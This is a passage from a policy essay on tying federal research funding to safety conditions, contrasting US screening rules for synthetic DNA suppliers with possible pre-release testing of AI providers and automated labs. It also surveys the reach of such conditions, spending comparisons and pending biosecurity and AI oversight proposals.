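Public funders have used ethics conditions too. Under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research program from 2014 to 2020, applicants in every field completed an ethics checklist. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how independent experts then screened many of the proposals selected for funding, with a deeper assessment for serious cases. Public money can therefore support such reviews on a large scale, although the checklist recorded the applicants'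 own view of their risks.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has considered a similar step. In August 2024, under section 10343 of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, it asked for public advice on how grant proposals should deal with ethical, social, safety and security risks. The request imposed no duty on applicants. NSF already asked them to describe their work's "broader impacts", and Stanford HAI suggested adding possible harms to that statement and having reviewers assess them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that without such a change, applicants have little reason to mention harm, because funders' criteria tend to cover only benefits. Even with the change, NSF would be judging what applicants wrote about risk, whereas the DNA rule depends on a test of the supplier.

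### An illustration: approved AI providers and labs

This hypothetical grant shows what an AI version of the DNA rule would need. In 2028, NIH pays a university to develop new enzymes. The award lets the researchers use only AI providers and automated labs that have passed a federal test. They ask an AI model to design the enzymes and plan the experiments, then send the plan to an automated lab. Before using either service, they check that it is on a public list.

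| Part of the rule | DNA under the 2026 Policy | Invented AI grant | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's duty | Buy only from Adherent Suppliers | Use only listed AI providers and labs | An award term that also covers free models |
| Customer check | Supplier verifies the customer | Provider or lab verifies the user and purpose | A common procedure |
| Content check | Screener checks the sequence | Provider checks requests and answers; lab checks protocols | An agreed definition of a dangerous request or protocol |
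| Standard | NIST writes it | A federal body writes it | An agreed standard |
| Test | NIST tests Screeners and suppliers | A federal body tests providers and labs | A tester with the authority, staff and money |
| Public list | HHS and the Department of Agriculture keep it | A federal agency keeps it | Test results on which to base it |
| Reports and records | Flagged orders go to federal authorities; suppliers keep records for eight years | Providers and labs report suspected misuse and keep logs | Rules on what to report and how long to keep logs |
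| Penalty | Loss of funds, ineligibility, False Claims Act liability | The same penalties, written into the award | Little, once the duty is clear |

The standard would be the hardest part to supply. A DNA screening test can use a set of sequences with known answers, but researchers measure dangerous AI abilities in many ways, from written questions to laboratory trials. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly. They also note that connecting a model to other software can produce help that the model alone would refuse to give. A provider could therefore pass a test of its model and still sell an unsafe research assistant built on it. For this reason, INHR/CNAS recommends testing models, robots and software together. In the hypothetical grant, the tester would therefore have to examine the AI provider and the automated lab together. The tester would also have to decide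 how much a provider could change its model before it had to be retested.

CAISI is the obvious candidate to do the testing. In August 2026, the Belfer Center was still asking the government to empower CAISI or a similar body to set standards for testing advanced AI. CSIS warns that proposed budget cuts threaten both CAISI and NIST. If NIH wrote the condition before anyone could run the test, it would have to rely on each provider's assurance that its safeguards worked, as happened with DNA suppliers under the 2024 Framework.

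## Whom a funding condition reaches and whom it misses

A funding condition can bind just the project that the government pays for or the whole institution that takes the money. It can also affect people who take no federal money, if suppliers change how they treat all their customers. If a university has one lab funded by an NIH grant and another funded by a private foundation, a condition on the project binds only the first lab, while a condition on the institution binds both. Neither condition binds a nearby startup with no federal funding, but the startup's DNA orders will still go through screening if its supplier screens everyone.

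### From the project to the institution

NIH has used institution-wide conditions since the 1970s. Its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) call for biosafety committees at research institutions, as Epstein and colleagues note. Since a 1978 revision, an institution that takes any NIH support for recombinant DNA research has had to apply the guidelines to all such research it conducts or sponsors, whoever pays. The foundation's lab would therefore have to follow them, and if it did not, NIH could cut funding elsewhere in the university.

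The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research did not bind companies without NIH money. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered these companies but passed none, so NIH invited them to comply voluntarily and register their own biosafety committees. Many did, partly to reassure neighbors and investors. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone who did recombinant DNA research in the city. The federal condition thus gave companies and cities a ready-made set of rules. But NIH had little power over a company that ignored them, and it is hard to know how closely the volunteers complied.

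Weathers, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in July 2025 that DNA screening should also cover entire institutions. He read Executive Order 14292 as already taking this approach, because its penalties hold institutions responsible for their researchers. Institution-wide coverage is also simpler to run, since a purchasing office can use one list of suppliers for every lab without tracing which account pays for each order. A 2022 California law takes a similar approach to universities the state owns, requiring the California State University system to write guidance for buying synthetic genes only from suppliers with safeguards.

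The reach of the 2026 Policy is less clear. CITI Program says the duty falls on recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding, which suggests that it covers the whole university. NTI, however, lists privately funded labs among those the policy leaves out. Neither account settles whether the policy covers a privately funded lab at a university that also takes federal grants. Given the penalties, a cautious university would apply the rule to its privately funded labs too.

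Weathers also wanted the condition to cover federal money for biomanufacturing, industrial biotechnology and agriculture, so that institutions could not avoid it by buying DNA through programs outside the life sciences. The 2026 Policy still covers only life-science funding. Some dangerous research has no federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates the share at 25 percent for research on human pathogens in the United States. A person who wants to cause harm may not belong to a research institution, so much of the public's protection depends on how suppliers handle customers without grants.

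### Whether suppliers screen everyone

Policymakers have long hoped that federal buyers would change the whole market. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended tying research money to purchasing from compliant suppliers. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, reported that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of US customers for double-stranded DNA. It concluded that a purchasing rule would give suppliers a strong incentive to screen, as Epstein and colleagues recount.

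A supplier that sells to both federal grantees and other customers has practical reasons to screen everyone. If it fills 10,000 orders a month and 6,000 come from grantees, it has already bought the software and trained the staff. To skip the other 4,000, it would have to find out who was paying for each order, and it could lose its place on the public list if it made a mistake. Software can check the extra orders cheaply, although investigating the matches takes skilled staff. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted by 王, hopes the policy will push companies to screen all their customers, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to.

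Foreign suppliers have a similar incentive if they want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, put the US share of the world's synthetic DNA purchases at 30 to 40 percent and note that major Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have attested that they screen. They think US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, assuming a rule that covers the entire US market. A funding condition gives suppliers a weaker incentive, because pharmaceutical companies and contract research firms are among the main buyers and much of their money is private.

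The best available count of suppliers comes from *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), which reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, or about one in ten, have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The count also weights small and large suppliers equally, and Mehta and Hopkins found that major suppliers commonly screened by 2024 while smaller ones were inconsistent. Most orders may therefore go through screening even if most suppliers don't screen. Even so, a determined customer with dangerous aims can keep looking for a supplier that doesn't.

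The funding condition also does not account for all existing screening. Several large suppliers formed a consortium with a common screening protocol in 2009, and the Venter Institute found widespread voluntary compliance six years later. The quality of that screening is disputed. In 2024 researchers reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders designed to expose weaknesses. The consortium called the test misleading because the suppliers knew the orders were connected to prominent MIT labs. The condition's effect on the market will be easier to judge after July 2027, when NIH's grantees must use the public list and smaller suppliers have to decide whether to qualify for it.

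Suppliers with only private customers may gain by not screening. According to Zakaria and colleagues, they can offer lower prices, faster delivery and less paperwork, and so attract customers whom other companies would question. Weathers adds that the price of DNA is falling faster than the cost of screening, which makes skipping screening more tempting over time. The 2026 Policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. The Policy also encourages screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for achieving this. The funding condition probably works best on large suppliers, many of which already screened, and worst on small firms with only private customers, which most need an incentive to screen.

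Monrad and colleagues, whose organization funds work on DNA security, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Meeting that target would still leave other gaps, because screening can miss dangerous sequences and the US condition does not bind foreign labs that take no American money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, also quoted by 王, says people can modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

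### How much AI work depends on federal money

Federal research money gives the government much less influence over AI. The federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research and development in the mid-2020s, according to published government counts. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or about 247 times the federal figure. The federal count predates the Genesis Mission, but even if federal spending had tripled to $9 billion, the companies' plans would still be about 82 times as large.

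These figures compare capital spending with research funding. The companies' capital spending goes to buildings, chips and power equipment, which also run finished AI models and serve ordinary cloud customers, and some of Amazon's goes to warehouses. Federal research money pays largely for people and experiments. The companies' own AI research budgets would make a fairer comparison, but the companies don't publish them separately. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, are not among the four companies, and they rent much of their computing power from larger firms. The comparison does show that none of the four needs a federal research grant to build its next model.

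Universities depend on federal money far more. Their labs use it to pay students and buy computing time, so a condition on grants could shape much academic AI research. National laboratories are even easier to reach, because the Energy Department owns most of them and can put a safety requirement in each lab's operating contract. The government could also attach conditions to public computing resources, such as the planned National AI Research Resource. AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* put that resource's federal cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. Samuel Curtis proposed a safety condition for its users, which would also bind researchers whose salaries come from elsewhere.

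A funding condition would reach some developers of biological AI models and miss others. University groups build many of these models, often with both federal grants and private gifts. But EvolutionaryScale, a company, built ESM3, and the Arc Institute, a privately funded nonprofit, built Evo 2 with university researchers and the chipmaker Nvidia. A condition on NIH grants would have missed EvolutionaryScale and might have reached only some of the scientists behind Evo 2. Both models were trained on public databases that governments help pay for, so a rule on access to sensitive new data, like the one Bloomfield and colleagues proposed, could reach private developers that a grant condition would miss.

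Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and her co-authors argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should oversee advanced biological models that could pose severe threats "whether or not they were developed with federal funding assistance," as Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reports. Under their proposal, governments would evaluate models before release if they were trained on very large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University objected that researchers first needed to learn what such models could do in a laboratory. Her objection concerns when to regulate, and it applies equally to federally funded and private models.

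### Rules for companies that take no grants

Many supporters of the DNA condition want Congress to go beyond it. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would bind everyone who makes and sells synthetic nucleic acids or the machines that produce them, so the startup's orders would be screened too. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's summary of the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, the Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Companies that broke them could face penalties of up to $750,000. The bill also contains a funding condition that would bar recipients of federal funds from buying from suppliers that don't comply.

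NTI calls the 2026 Policy a workable system for federally funded science. It wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal money. NTI hopes it will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

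A June 2026 open letter shows broad support for mandatory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize the letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which asks Congress to make both practices mandatory throughout the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Esvelt, Monrad, the president of NTI, and executives of DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience. Some signatories have a commercial interest, since a law would impose the same costs on competitors that skip screening. The AI executives endorsed a duty on DNA suppliers, and the letter asks for no new duty on AI developers.

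The government could set safety conditions for AI companies through its contracts with them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), sent on May 11, proposed requiring large developers to pass a pre-release safety review to be eligible for federal contracts. The review would cover cyberattacks and weapons, including biological weapons. It would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would help design the tests. Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) noted that reviews were voluntary at the time.

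This condition could spread through the market more easily than the DNA rule. A DNA supplier can screen one order and skip the next, but an AI company usually sells much the same model to everyone, so a review for the government's benefit would also protect private customers. A company could keep its commercial model out of the review by building a separate government version, unless the review covered all its frontier models. It could also give up the contracts. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales, including $200 million from federal agencies, would lose 1 percent of its revenue, which might be less than it would lose by delaying a major release.

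Besides relying on contracts, the group used its letter to propose mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and to ask Congress to write the system into law. Three weeks later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed binding federal standards that would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also calls for mandatory reviews and describes CAISI's $15 million budget as too small for the work.

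The government also supports AI companies through tax breaks, loans and faster permits, which matter more to them than research grants. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes that Congress attach conditions to all such support for AI and data center firms. A company that broke them would have to repay money in proportion to the breach, and repeated breaches would end its eligibility. Independent data, rather than self-attestation, would have to confirm compliance. The paper cites the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories, as a warning because many of that law's conditions were not legally binding and officials weakened them in practice.

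AI Now's conditions concern wages, energy, water use and financial disclosure, so they would not make a model safer. Congress could attach a safety test to the same support, and the threat of losing a large tax break would influence a data center owner more than the threat of losing a small grant. But that would take a new law, and one of the main attractions of a funding condition is that it doesn't need one.

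### The case for a narrow condition

Members of Congress introduced DNA screening bills in July 2023, and more than three years later none has become law. The White House moved faster at first, with OSTP issuing the 2024 Framework six months after Biden's order. A funding condition also costs less to set up than a new regulator, because agencies already manage grants. According to Epstein and colleagues, a federal working group convened in 2007 chose voluntary guidance over legislation for similar reasons.

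Mistakes in a funding condition are also easier to correct than mistakes in a statute. A 2004 law against making the smallpox virus defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered a related virus used in the vaccine. A federal advisory board recommended repeal two years later, but the law is still in force. By contrast, the 2024 Framework at first treated any sequence unique to a regulated organism as a concern. After scientists objected, OSTP took less than five months to narrow the definition to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

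Broader rules could also do harm. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could protect large DNA suppliers from competition, because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that federal review of AI models would slow innovation and invite political interference. It cites China, which first required companies to register their algorithms and a year later required security assessments before they released generative AI services to the public.

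These are good reasons to start with a funding condition, but weaker reasons to stop there. If officials can correct a rule in five months, a new president can also withdraw it, and the 2026 Policy arrived 15 months late even though it didn't have to go through Congress. A statute can also leave room for correction. S. 3741, for example, would require the Commerce Department to update its rules at least every two years. Relying on a funding condition alone would also leave a larger gap in AI than in the life sciences. A condition on life-science grants covers most US research on human pathogens and many of the DNA suppliers' customers. A condition on AI research grants, even if an agency could write it quickly and easily, would leave out the companies that build the most capable models.
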